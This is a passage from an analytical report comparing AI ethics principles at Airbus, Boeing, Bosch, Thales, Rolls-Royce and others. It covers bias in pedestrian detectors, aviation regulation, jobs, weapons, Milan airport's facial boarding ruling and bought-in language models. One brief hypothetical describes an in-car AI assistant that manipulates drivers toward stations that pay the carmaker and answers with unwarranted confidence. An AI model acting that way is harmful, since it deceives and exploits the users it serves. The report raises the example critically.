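| Continental | A section on fairness, with hiring as an example | Unfair treatment |
| Bosch | Respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Unfair treatment, by implication |
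| Boeing | Nothing in its five principles | None |
| Rolls-Royce | Checks on algorithms and training data | All three |
| Aerospace Industries Association | "Objectivity", and advice on testing data and models | Statistical error and unfair treatment |
| Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman | "Equitable" AI, as the Pentagon defined it | Unclear |

Bosch's reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives engineers little guidance. The United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948 with governments in mind. It forbids distinctions by race, colour, sex, language and several other characteristics, ending with "other status", but does not list age. To apply it to the emergency braking systems Bosch supplies, the company's engineers would have to decide whether detecting adults more reliably than children is a distinction between people or just a limit of the camera.

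The Pentagon's definition of "equitable" is unclear because it refers to "unintended bias," which could mean a statistical error or unfair treatment. The advisers who drafted the principle avoided the word "fair" because the armed forces want an unfair advantage over their enemies.

### Aletheia's bias spreadsheet

The most practical tool for finding bias comes from Rolls-Royce (2021), which released it with the second version of Aletheia. It is a pre-configured Excel spreadsheet, adapted from a method for managing risk in "very complex and novel systems". According to Rolls-Royce, it helps teams assess, identify and reduce the risk of unintended bias in an AI system's requirements, algorithms and data sets. Covering the requirements is sensible, because bias can enter before anyone collects data. If a braking system is required only to detect adults crossing the road, it will leave out children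 even with perfect data and a perfect algorithm.

The description fits a common engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, though Rolls-Royce doesn't name its method in the announcement. In this method, a team lists the ways something could go wrong, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. For a car's pedestrian detector, with invented scores, one entry might be "few children in the training photographs". The result could be fatal (10), the gap is quite likely (6) and an overall accuracy figure would hide it (8), so the product is 480. Adding photographs of children might cut the likelihood to 3, and testing the detector separately on children might cut the difficulty of detection to 2, which would reduce the product to 60.

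Multiplying scores can mislead. A fatal fault that is unlikely and easy to detect scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is moderate on every count scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and ranks above it. A team using this method therefore needs a separate rule that it must deal with any fatal fault, whatever its score. The method also covers only what the team thinks to list, so a team that has never considered wheelchair users will leave them out, and its spreadsheet won't show the omission.

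Lee Glazier of Rolls-Royce told UNSW BusinessThink that screening questions at the start are used to decide whether a project could have an ethical impact, and that only a "tiny point one of a percentage" of the company's projects go on to complete the framework. Most of the others don't involve AI. Under the company's life-cycle chart, a team then moves to the bias module if the system is too complex for its risk of bias to be judged easily. A team usually discovers that a system works badly for some people by testing it on them, but both decisions come before that test, and a team that expects no problem may never run it.

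Rolls-Royce's own example of the framework in use is an AI borescope tool, which inspects metal. For item 15, the company cites the variety of engines in the tool's training data, which is the right answer for a statistical error. Item 11 also calls for an assessment of "bias or discrimination impact". Rolls-Royce answers that the algorithms follow its software standards, which doesn't show whether anyone made the assessment.

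A tool for inspecting turbine blades can still disadvantage some of the people who use it. The tool uses a red and green colour theme to distinguish reviewing a result from approving it, and about one man in twelve of northern European descent has trouble telling red from green. The practical harm may be small, because the tool also displays messages and many employers test inspectors' colour vision. But a team that looked for bias only in its photographs could miss this kind of disadvantage.

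Rolls-Royce worked with cancer specialists to adapt Aletheia for hospitals. The hospital version of item 15 drops the allowance for deliberate bias and tells teams to be open about how well nomograms, charts for estimating a patient's outlook, apply to other patients. Matthew Katz, a radiation oncologist in Massachusetts who took part, pointed out that medical data come largely from clinical trials and research, often published by elite institutions, and leave many people out. Dropping the allowance may have gone too far, since software that looks for a rare cancer needs extra examples as much as software that looks for cracks does.

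### How a good average hides missed children

The framework's five checks on a running system, which Rolls-Royce says can detect bias in service, would probably not reveal poor performance for one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's detector finds 99% of adults and 80% of children, and that 5% of the pedestrians it meets are children. Its overall score is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%

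The stored tests would show no change. Checking a sample of pictures with a second, approved method would reveal the missed children only if someone sorted the results by age.

Two other detectors make useful comparisons. Detector B finds 98% of everyone, and detector C finds 80% of everyone.

| Detector | Adults found | Children found | Overall | Children missed per 10,000 pedestrians | All pedestrians missed per 10,000 |
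|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 98.05% | 100 | 195 |
| B | 98% | 98% | 98% | 10 | 200 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100 | 2,000 |

A buyer who ranks detectors by overall score will choose detector A, even though it misses ten times as many children as detector B. Children make up 5% of the pedestrians A encounters but more than half of those it misses.

Researchers often measure the difference between groups directly. The *equal opportunity difference* is the share of one group that the system finds minus the share of the other:

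P(found | child) − P(found | adult)

System A's detection rate is 19 percentage points lower for children than for adults. Systems B and C have no gap, so by this measure C looks as fair as B, although it misses ten times as many people. A's maker could close the gap by making the system worse at finding adults. A better requirement sets a minimum for every group. For example, only B would meet the requirement that "the system shall find at least 98% of adults and at least 98% of children".

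To show that a detector meets this minimum, testers need enough pictures of each group. By the reasoning used earlier for rare failures, they need about 150 pictures of children without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 2%. If 5% of pedestrians are children, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians will include about 150. But if testers also want 150 children at night in the rain, and a quarter of pedestrians appear at night and a tenth of those in rain, they need a random sample of 120,000. The practical solution is to over-sample again, this time in the test data, by seeking out children on wet nights.

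Someone also has to record pedestrians' age and skin colour so that testers can find out which people a braking system fails to detect. This conflicts with privacy, which most of the companies also promise. The Aerospace Industries Association advises companies to collect only the personal data an application needs, and a braking system doesn't need these details to stop. A company can ease the conflict by recording them only for a protected test set and never in the cars.

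### Pedestrian detectors and the people they miss

The invented gap of 19 points between adults and children is close to what researchers have measured. Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs from Europe and the United States in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). Two people independently labelled pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The American photographs already had skin tone labels. The researchers counted a pedestrian as found if the detector's box overlapped the true position by more than half. They excluded anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the test covered only the easier cases.

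The 2023 preprint, whose title refers to this finding, reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. In the final version, presented at a software engineering conference as *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often, by 0.44 points, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both versions have the same numbers of photographs and labels, so the change probably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors. The gap between children and adults changed little, from 19.67 to 20.14 points. Anyone who cites this research as evidence that self-driving cars endanger dark-skinned people is relying on a result that the final version replaced.

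The final averages for the eight detectors are as follows.

| Group | Missed in all pictures | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

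Li and colleagues tested each detector on four sets of photographs. The detectors did significantly worse on children than on adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and photo set. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gaps. One of them, Faster R-CNN, missed 26.1% of children, five times the rate for adults (5.2%).

The average result for skin tone needs careful reading because it combines two very different kinds of detector. Four general-purpose detectors missed between 3% and 8% of the people with skin tone labels, while four specialised ones missed between 43% and 65%. Three of the general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by two to four percentage points. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), an earlier study of American street photographs, used other detectors and a different scoring method,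 and found uniformly worse detection of people with darker skin. The evidence on skin tone in pedestrian detection is therefore unsettled, and a carmaker can only find out how its own system performs by testing it.

The average gap between children and adults was nearly the same in rain (21.6 points) as in other weather (21.3), but in rain it was no longer statistically significant for three of the four specialised detectors. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test included only about 20 of them. With so few, a detector that misses half of everyone would need a gap of roughly 22 points before a statistical test could tell it from chance. A company that reports "no significant difference between groups" should also report how many people were in each group.

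Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels are children. To check whether this imbalance had distorted the result, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with random samples of the adults, down to a fifth of them, and the gap remained. So the imbalance in the test set doesn't explain the gap, but this check doesn't show whether training the detectors on more children would narrow it.

Size may be the main cause, since children fill fewer pixels and the pedestrians that detectors missed also tended to be small in the picture. If that is the whole explanation, children are still at greater risk, even though a manufacturer might object that the detector treats everyone alike and simply needs enough pixels. Suppose a detector needs a person to be a certain height in the picture and finds an adult of 1.75 metres at a distance of 70 metres. It will find a child of 1.10 metres at 44 metres.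 A car at 100 km/h that starts braking 0.2 seconds after detection, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 54 metres to stop. It stops well short of the adult but hits the child at about 45 km/h. In that case, a camera with more pixels, or a lower speed where children may be about, would help more than a larger collection of photographs.

Li and colleagues tested research models on single photographs, whereas a car sees many frames a second and may also have radar, so these miss rates are not the rates at which cars would hit people. If misses in successive frames were independent, five frames would cut the chance of missing a child entirely from 43.9% to 1.6%, and an adult from 23.8% to 0.08%. Everyone would be safer, but children would be about 20 times as likely to be missed as adults, up from less than twice as likely. Real misses are not independent, because a child who is too small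 to detect in one frame is nearly the same size in the next.

### Fingers, voices and eyes

The best evidence that unequal performance can be a safety problem comes from the pulse oximeter, a device without machine learning. It clips to a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that passes through. Hospitals depend on pulse oximeters, and pilots of small unpressurised aircraft use them to check that they are getting enough oxygen. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood taken from patients' arteries within ten minutes. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which seems safe, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of Black patients' samples and 3.6% of white patients'. In records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

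The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings. Its 2013 guidance had advised makers to test on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it proposed at least 150 people, chosen to cover the range of skin tones. The FDA treated the difference between groups as part of its existing responsibility for accuracy, rather than as a social question outside its remit, because readings that are wrong three times as often for some patients are inaccurate.

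Speech recognition has a similar record, which matters to any company that wants pilots or drivers to give spoken commands. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues played recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans to systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make far fewer mistakes, but they can fail in new ways. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. It did so somewhat more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder, and when speakers left longer silences, as a pilot under stress may do.

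Cars increasingly use a camera to judge whether the driver is awake. In 2022 a Chinese motoring blogger complained that his Xpeng car repeatedly misread his small eyes as a sign that he was dozing. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the cause is easy to understand. An alarm that goes off whenever the eyes are open less than, for example, four millimetres will go off repeatedly for some alert drivers and never for some sleepy ones. Comparing drivers with their own normal eye opening would be fairer and would also catch more sleepy people. The estimate must be right for every driver if the car hands over control in an emergency.

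### The aerospace industry's two positions

In its April 2025 paper on AI governance, the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) advised companies to assess fairness and bias for each use of AI. It gave the example of airport security screening, which should not "exhibit bias based on race, gender, or nationality". It said that a plan for testing a model for bias was essential, and warned that bias could lead to "potentially dangerous outcomes in aerospace applications". To address bias, it suggested using more diverse training data, building constraints into the algorithm, and combining several models.

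In its later policy principles, which appear to date from January 2026, the Aerospace Industries Association told aviation regulators to keep their rules focused on safety. It wrote that bias and discrimination "are important but fall outside the remit of aviation safety regulators".

The two positions are compatible. The AIA's advice on fairness was for companies and its advice on remit was for governments, and a person can believe that employers should not discriminate without wanting the FAA to enforce that. The airport example supports the AIA, since the Transportation Security Administration runs passenger screening, not the FAA. The FAA's engineers have no special knowledge of discrimination law, and every question they add to a certification takes time from questions about wings and engines. Countries also agree much more about what makes an aircraft safe than about what counts as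 discrimination, so a regulator that judged both would make its approvals harder for other countries to accept, and the AIA wants them accepted. Much of the AI in an aircraft also has nothing to do with differences between people.

This reasoning works for a recruitment tool. It fails for a function whose rate of error depends on who is in front of it, because there the bias is a matter of system-level safety, which the AIA itself wants regulators to focus on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cockpit system dangerously misunderstands a spoken command once in a million flight hours for 95% of crews, and once in 10,000 hours for the 5% who have an accent it rarely heard in training. The average rate is

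0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/10,000 ≈ 6 per million hours

The FAA's limit for major failures is an average of about ten per million hours, so the system passes. But an airline whose pilots all have the unfamiliar accent would have 100 failures per million hours, ten times the limit, without its passengers knowing. A regulator could discover this only by asking how the system performs for different groups, which is a question about bias.

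The FAA already makes rules about differences between people when they affect safety. Airliners must be designed so that pilots from 5 feet 2 inches to 6 feet 3 inches tall can reach and fully move the controls. For aircraft with more than 44 seats, manufacturers must also show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds. When they demonstrate this with a full load of volunteers, at least 40% must be female and at least 35% over 50, because a cabin full of fit young men would empty faster than a typical one. These rules still have gaps, since roughly a quarter of American women are shorter than 5 feet 2 inches, and the evacuation test uses dolls in place of infants.

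In its concept paper on machine learning, the European regulator, EASA, wants applicants to avoid unfair bias in data and models where it could harm performance and safety. This is a workable boundary. A certifier would examine a detector that overlooks short people on a taxiway and leave a biased recruitment tool to others. The AIA could accept the same boundary without giving up its main argument. A manufacturer could cite the AIA's current sentence as a reason to refuse when an examiner asks for results by accent, height or skin tone.

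### The Pentagon drops "equitable"

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was the main sponsor of the word "equitable" in the United States but no longer supports it. On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX in Texas that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, along with other ideas he associated with diversity programmes and social justice. He said responsible AI at the department would mean objectively truthful AI, used securely and lawfully. In a strategy memorandum issued at the same time, he ordered officials to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to use them when choosing what to buy.

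Hegseth objected to ideological tuning, by which he meant training that serves a social cause by stopping a chatbot from answering truthfully. This adds a fourth meaning of bias, political slant, which the 2020 definition of "equitable" was not written to address. The older meanings still matter to soldiers. A target-recognition system trained mostly on pictures taken in deserts may mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle in a snowy town. A commander would want that unintended bias fixed whatever the department calls it. The Pentagon's reliability principle partly addresses this problem, but tests of overall reliability can miss a weakness that affects a small group.

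Neither of the two contractors that adopted the principles appears to have removed the word. Lockheed Martin's page, updated four months after the speech, still lists it, and so does Northrop Grumman's undated page. The companies may believe in the principle, or nobody may have reread the pages. The reason will matter little in practice, because a contractor builds what the contract specifies, and the department can add a test for objectivity or leave out a test for unequal performance whatever its suppliers publish.

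A company that wanted to keep the substance but avoid the word could copy the Aerospace Industries Association, which put the Pentagon's phrase under the heading "objectivity" nine months before the speech. Hegseth now uses "objectivity" to mean freedom from ideology, so a supplier that promises objective AI could be using the word in either sense.

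## Harm to workers, the public and society

*Societal harm* is harm that occurs even though a product works as its designers intended. For example, a passport gate that recognises every traveller correctly can still harm people if the police later search its records to find out who flew to a protest. Harm from a biased detector's unequal error rates is different because it comes from the product's mistakes.

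Engineers who analyse product failures will usually miss harms such as lost jobs and loss of privacy, because they start from a failure or a wrong output and trace it to an injury. The FAA's severity classes cover deaths, injuries and extra work for the crew, and have no category for either harm. A company could still add "the airport can track a passenger's movements" to its list of hazards if someone thought of it.

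The table shows how five companies' texts address four kinds of societal harm. "Task" means the text gives somebody something specific to do about the harm, and "mention" means the text covers it only in a general phrase.

| Text | Work | Weapons and misuse by buyers | People who talk to the system or are watched by it | Bought-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, human rights page | mention | task | mention | mention |
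| Boeing, article with five principles | mention | absent | mention | mention |
| Thales, Charter | mention | absent | task | absent |
| Thales, 2026 paper | mention | mention | mention | mention |
| Rolls-Royce, Aletheia 2.0 | task | mention | task | mention |
| Bosch, code in brief | absent | mention | mention | absent |

### Work

Of these five companies, only Rolls-Royce gives project teams specific tasks to address AI's effect on jobs. Item 3 of its Aletheia Framework requires the team to understand how the system will affect people's behaviour. Under items 4 and 5, the team must work with employees or their representatives to look for job changes early, and must explore retraining or redeployment. Items 6 and 7 extend this to suppliers and, "as appropriate", customers. The team must warn them as soon as possible if the AI threatens their business. Item 8 calls for frequent communication.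 Under item 9, the team must consider whether the company needs to preserve any skills that people would otherwise lose.

These items require analysis and discussion, but none of them protects a job. The test in item 9 is "the good of the business", so a skill that matters only to the person who has it can disappear. Under item 1, a team must show that the AI improves the well-being of employees or the public, but under item 2 it can show improved competitiveness instead. A project that benefits only shareholders could therefore pass both.

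If the company's borescope tool cuts an inspection from 90 minutes to 10, one inspector can do the work of nine. Even if airlines then inspect twice as often, they need only two of the nine. Some of those inspectors may work for an independent repair shop. Items 6 and 7 would then provide a warning to their employer but no commitments to the inspectors.

Lost skills can also become a safety problem. A person who does the independent check in item 18 must be able to find a crack without the software's marks, and will lose that ability if the software does nearly all the looking. A team should therefore answer item 9 before it relies on a person for item 18.

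The other companies write about work in more general terms. Boeing wants technology to enhance people's abilities and not replace them, and has trained 8,000 employees in generative AI. It reports that AI assistants can save office staff up to two hours a day. In an eight-hour day, that would let three people do the work of four. Boeing says its virtual assistants free technical staff for higher-value work, but doesn't say what happens if there isn't enough of it. Airbus promises AI training for all employees and lists "valuing people" among its sustainability goals. In its Charter, Thales also promises training for everyone. It goes further in its 2026 paper, advising companies to ask whether each project needs AI at all and naming employment among the effects to consider.

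*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in which 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 for eight hypothetical AI scenarios. The average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. EASA (2025) presented that figure as the professionals' acceptance of AI, but it is the average of all three ratings, and acceptance alone scored 4.34. At least one scenario was rejected by 171 respondents, which EASA gives as two thirds but is nearly three quarters.

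The scenario about lost skills scored lowest, at 3.62. It is set in 2035, when AI keeps aircraft apart over several countries. Human controllers train in a simulator every three months but step in only about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controllers must take over. Asked whether they would accept that the controllers were ready, 49% of respondents answered negatively and 33% positively. One respondent wrote that "when the AI fails, people will not be able to react". The most common request from those who objected was for regular manual practice, and 89% of all respondents wanted regulators to deal with the loss of skills.

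The low score measures how far people trust their own skills after years of disuse, not whether they dislike AI. The same respondents gave 4.71 to a scenario in which a controller works alongside an AI colleague. The sample also limits what the survey can show, because EASA sent the survey to people already interested in its AI work and spread it online for three weeks, ending in January 2024. About 76% of respondents worked directly with AI and 81% were men. Controllers and mechanics who have never used AI may be more or less worried.

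Pilots' unions take a firmer position. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations insist that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that training must preserve pilots' core skills. Unions can be expected to defend jobs, but the survey independently supports their argument about skills, since most of its respondents did not represent pilots and many build AI themselves.

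### Weapons and what a buyer does with them

A drone that recognises vehicles works as intended when it finds the vehicle its operator is looking for, whether that is a tank or an ambulance. The harm it does depends on the buyer, which may be a government the manufacturer cannot control.

Airbus describes the most developed safeguard. Before a proposed defence sale reaches the export control stage, the company assesses the risk that the buyer will use the product to violate human rights or the law of armed conflict. It considers the product and the country, and looks more closely when the risk is higher. Depending on the result, someone may have to decide whether the bid goes ahead. Some contracts also require the buyer to respect the Geneva Conventions and the Arms Trade Treaty.

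This process covers defence products in general, and Airbus does not say how many sales it has stopped. Airbus says that its AI principles build the law of armed conflict into its AI, but none of the six principles mentions weapons, targets or buyers. The assessment takes place before the sale, which suits a transport aircraft better than a system trained on data. A buyer who retrains a vehicle detector on its own photographs can change what the system looks for without buying anything new. To cover such changes, Airbus would have to repeat the assessment at each major software update and restrict retraining in the contract.

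In its one sentence on buyers, Bosch says that an AI product and its use should respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The next sentence says that the product's use must comply with the laws of the countries for which Bosch made it. These requirements could conflict if, for example, a government passed a law requiring cars to report every journey to the police. Bosch's wording would then make obeying the law a "must" and respecting human rights a "should".

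Rolls-Royce, which also makes engines for military aircraft, requires an export control manager to approve a project's data flows. That can stop technical data from reaching the wrong country, but it doesn't cover what customers do with the finished product. Boeing's article doesn't discuss misuse by buyers. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman use their main customer's AI principles, which do little to restrain that customer.

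Thales has published several statements on military AI, though its Charter has no clause on weapons. In *Responsible AI in action*, Thales' head of AI says that the Charter follows the recommendations of bodies such as the French government's Defence Ethics Committee. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones, as long as a human chain of command remains in place. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that a Thales white paper on military AI calls for machine intelligence to strengthen human authority and not undermine it.

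The interview says that operators can take control of every Thales product at any time, but the Thales Charter allows systems in which nobody can intervene in real time, and relies on a prior risk analysis for those. The Charter is more realistic, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But readers who trust the interview would wrongly believe that Thales had ruled out such systems.

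Surveillance technology raises the same problem, even though it is not a weapon. When campaigners asked about border control technology in the Middle East and North Africa, Thales replied that its identity products give people a legal identity and meet privacy rules such as the European Union's and California's. Those rules were not written to restrain border police in another region, so a product can meet every European privacy requirement and still help a government find and detain people whom European law would protect.

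### An airport that worked as intended

In May 2024, Milan's Linate airport introduced FaceBoarding, which let passengers go through security and board by showing their faces. Its operator, SEA, advertised it as "safe, simple and fast", according to Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog halts facial recognition at Milan airport* (2025). The Italian privacy regulator suspended the system in September 2025 and ruled in March 2026 that it had been unlawful, though all three of SEA's claims may have been true.

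The ruling, Garante's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), describes how the system worked. Passengers registered at a kiosk or in an app by scanning an identity document, their boarding pass and their face. The system turned the face into a *biometric template*, a set of numbers that describes it. At the gate, a camera made a new template and searched for a match.

European privacy regulators distinguish two ways of checking passengers' faces. In *authentication*, the gate compares a face with one template, which can stay on the passenger's phone. In *identification*, the gate searches a whole collection of templates, which somebody has to keep. Whoever keeps a central collection can use it for purposes that no passenger agreed to, such as finding out who was at the airport on a given morning. The collection is also a target for thieves, and passengers cannot change their faces as they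 would a stolen password.

FaceBoarding used identification. SEA encrypted the passport and boarding pass data but stored the templates unencrypted on its own servers. It kept the templates until the end of the year for the 22,212 people who had joined its long-term programme. According to the privacy notice, app users' templates stayed only on their phones, but inspectors found them on the servers.

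The system also scanned people who had never registered. Three of the 12 security gates were open to everyone, and their cameras made a template of each face to check for a match. SEA argued that signs warned passengers and that it deleted the templates of unregistered people within 1.5 seconds. The regulator answered that even a brief scan needs a legal basis, and SEA had none. The ruling's count of 24,550 people affected includes only those who registered. Another 3.26 million passengers travelled on the same routes, so if one in ten of them used the three gates, SEA scanned more than 320,000 faces without consent.

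SEA had reason to think it was acting properly. It had assessed the security arrangements before the launch and judged them adequate. The regulator had also inspected a trial system in 2023 without objecting, although that system had a different design and supplier. After the 2025 inspection, SEA encrypted the templates, and by October it had deleted all the data.

Thales supplied the system that processed passengers' faces at Milan airport, according to Biometric Update's *Italian data watchdog suspends Milan airport's biometric boarding system*. The regulator found against only the airport operator, SEA, because the operator decides what happens to passengers' data. Spain's regulator fined the airport operator Aena over a similar central collection of biometric data. It reasoned that an airport could speed up queues by less intrusive means, such as scanning documents, Biometric Update reports.

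The table applies each company's most relevant commitment to Linate, whether or not the company had anything to do with the airport.

| Text | Commitment | Result at Linate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | "Strict" data privacy standards | Impossible to judge without knowing the standards |
| Boeing | Privacy | Impossible to judge without a definition |
| Bosch | Product and use should respect the Universal Declaration | Open to argument, since the Declaration forbids only "arbitrary" interference with privacy |
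| Thales, Charter | Developers strive to limit the data to what the purpose needs | Open to argument, since a company can strive and fall short |
| Thales, 2026 paper | Use must not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires | Fails, by the Spanish regulator's reasoning |
| Rolls-Royce, item 23 | The person has agreed to the use of their data | Fails for passengers who had not registered |
| Rolls-Royce, item 24 | The design protects data from unwanted access | Fails, because the templates were unencrypted |

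Rolls-Royce doesn't make airport gates, but its checklist would have caught the most problems, provided the team answered honestly. SEA believed its security was adequate and might have said so under item 24. Item 23 is harder to answer wrongly, because a passenger who never registered clearly hasn't agreed to anything. Thales's test of necessity is the most useful for designers, because it leads them to ask whether the template could stay on the phone.

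Employers can watch workers with the same kind of technology. In EASA's survey, a system that monitors a pilot's body to judge workload received the second-lowest score, 4.18. This scenario drew 580 of the 2,395 objections and suggestions, more than any other. Respondents feared intrusion and a possible threat to their careers. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* puts the data rights of aviation professionals under the first heading of its summary. Such a system could improve safety, because a tired pilot is a hazard, but a pilot who thinks the airline will use the data in a disciplinary case may switch it off or hide symptoms.

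### A car that talks

A voice assistant in a car raises different problems if it uses a language model. When a driver asks whether the tyres are safe, it may answer with equal confidence whether it has read the pressure sensors or guessed. Asked for a charging station, it might recommend one whose owner pays the carmaker, even though a cheaper one is 10 kilometres closer. The software would be doing what its makers intended, so no failure analysis would list the extra cost or the misplaced trust.

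Airbus comes closest to forbidding manipulation. It states in its principle on human agency that its AI respects people's rights to "independent thought, decision-making, and action". But Airbus makes no cars. Bosch, which supplies carmakers, says its AI products "must kindle people's enthusiasm". A designer could take that as a reason to make an assistant more charming, which is the wrong goal when the driver should doubt it. Boeing's practice of training models to give no answer when they lack data, and of linking answers to a source, would help with the tyres but not with the charging station, where the assistant has the data and a source.

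The aviation regulator, EASA, is more specific. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, its presentation for its proposed rules, states that AI that works with a person as a team must carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. Nobody can show that a risk is zero, but a developer could test for manipulation. A requirement for the car might read: "In a trial, drivers who use the assistant shall choose the cheapest suitable charging station at least as often as drivers who see a plain list."

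### Models that somebody else trained

Few manufacturers will train such a language model themselves. Boeing's principles cover its more than 70 generative AI applications for employees, but the article that describes them doesn't name the suppliers of the models. The safeguard Boeing describes most clearly is keeping its data inside a secure network. That protects Boeing's secrets but gives no assurance about how a supplier collected its training data.

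In May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models (*Airbus signs partnership to incorporate AI in aerospace applications*, Asian Aviation, 2026). Airbus will buy licences for all of Mistral's products and can run them on its own computers. It plans to use them for technical documents, engineering support and military cyber investigations, and the two companies are exploring the use of object-recognition models on board aircraft. The announcement calls the AI ethical and trustworthy but doesn't describe any check of Mistral's models against Airbus's six principles.

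Airbus's promises about its AI extend to any application that it deploys, so they cover one built on a Mistral model. How much Airbus can verify depends on the principle:

- Airbus can test safety and robustness itself, by running the application on its own cases. Because it can host the model, it can also freeze the version it tested, whereas a supplier that hosts a model can change it at any time.
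- Fairness is partly testable. Airbus can compare results between groups of people, but it can't correct the training data.
- Airbus can't judge by testing outputs whether the supplier had permission to use its training texts, or how it treated the people who labelled them. It needs documents from Mistral, and a contract that entitles it to them.

The agreement gives Airbus access to Mistral's researchers and influence over Mistral's future products. That access and influence could help with all of this if Airbus uses them to get more than new features.

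Rolls-Royce would have more trouble than Airbus because its rules are more exact. Item 12 of Aletheia requires a team to state clearly where all the training data came from. A team that builds on another company's language model can do this only if that company discloses its sources in detail. Item 32 calls for a formal risk assessment before anyone transfers knowledge from one AI system to another, which seems to cover adapting a general model to a new job. Rolls-Royce published both items in 2021, before most companies had a chatbot. A supplier's refusal to disclose information would probably become a common reason for skipping an item.

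Thales's 2026 paper covers general-purpose models and lists respect for copyright in training data as a principle. It doesn't explain how a company that only buys a model should check this.

### Uses that a company rules out

A *red line* is a use that a company refuses regardless of the benefit or the price. Bosch, for example, refuses to let AI trade some people's lives for others'.

Read literally, this red line would forbid Bosch from tuning an emergency brake. A more sensitive setting finds more pedestrians but also causes more false braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting saves ten pedestrians a year and causes two deaths in rear-end collisions, while another saves six and causes none. Choosing either setting weighs some people's lives against others'. The red line makes sense if it forbids only machines that choose between particular people at the moment of the crash,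 for example by swerving towards the older of two pedestrians. Bosch doesn't spell out this distinction, so its engineers have to make it themselves.

Thales sets firmer limits, but they are not about AI. Its *Supporting human rights and fundamental freedoms* rules out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2019 the company also promised to stop making equipment that contains white phosphorus, and it reports that it has made none since 30 June 2022. An outsider can check these promises because each one names a specific kind of object. The list does not include autonomous weapons, so a drone that chose its own targets would break none of these promises if it carried an ordinary explosive.

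Rolls-Royce's item 26 is a narrow prohibition on moving personal data out of the legal zone where it belongs, such as the European Economic Area. Airbus strictly limits access to its most sensitive AI capabilities but doesn't say which uses it would refuse. Boeing's article doesn't rule out any uses.

Companies may avoid red lines because customers change their minds. A manufacturer that rules out autonomous weapons today could lose its largest buyer if that buyer is a government and later decides to order them. A vague principle does not carry this risk, so a red line is stronger evidence of a company's intentions.

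### Law, general policy or AI principles

A manufacturer could argue that none of this belongs in its AI principles. Elected governments decide which weapons a country may export, and a company that judged its customers' wars would be accountable to nobody. Privacy law already protects passengers, and it stopped FaceBoarding when no company's principles did. General policies may also work better than AI-specific ones. Landmines are objectionable even without software, and Thales's ban on them is clearer than anything in its Charter. Separate lists of principles for each new technology can overlap and contradict each other, as Thales's statements on human control do.

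The argument is sound where the law is clear, applies to the buyer and takes effect in time. At Linate, the law met only the first two conditions. On 24 May 2024, 17 days after the system opened, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, published an opinion that such a central collection was unlawful. FaceBoarding ran for almost 16 more months. A supplier with a firm rule of its own, such as "templates stay on the passenger's phone", could have prevented the central collection before anyone installed a camera.

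Few laws address the other harms. In most countries, employers can legally dismiss inspectors because software does their work, if they follow the procedure. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the European Union's AI Act does not cover AI made exclusively for military use. A general human rights policy would apply in principle to all these cases, but an engineer designing a data store may never read it. The project team sees a checklist item while it can still change the design.

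Naming these harms also has drawbacks. A list that covers everything from brake thresholds to the conduct of wars encourages superficial answers, and Rolls-Royce already allows teams to skip items. A company would do better to leave out the harms that the law addresses in time and cover those that depend on its own choices. A maker of hangar software would cover inspectors' skills and jobs, for example, and a company that buys language models would include the evidence it demands from the supplier.

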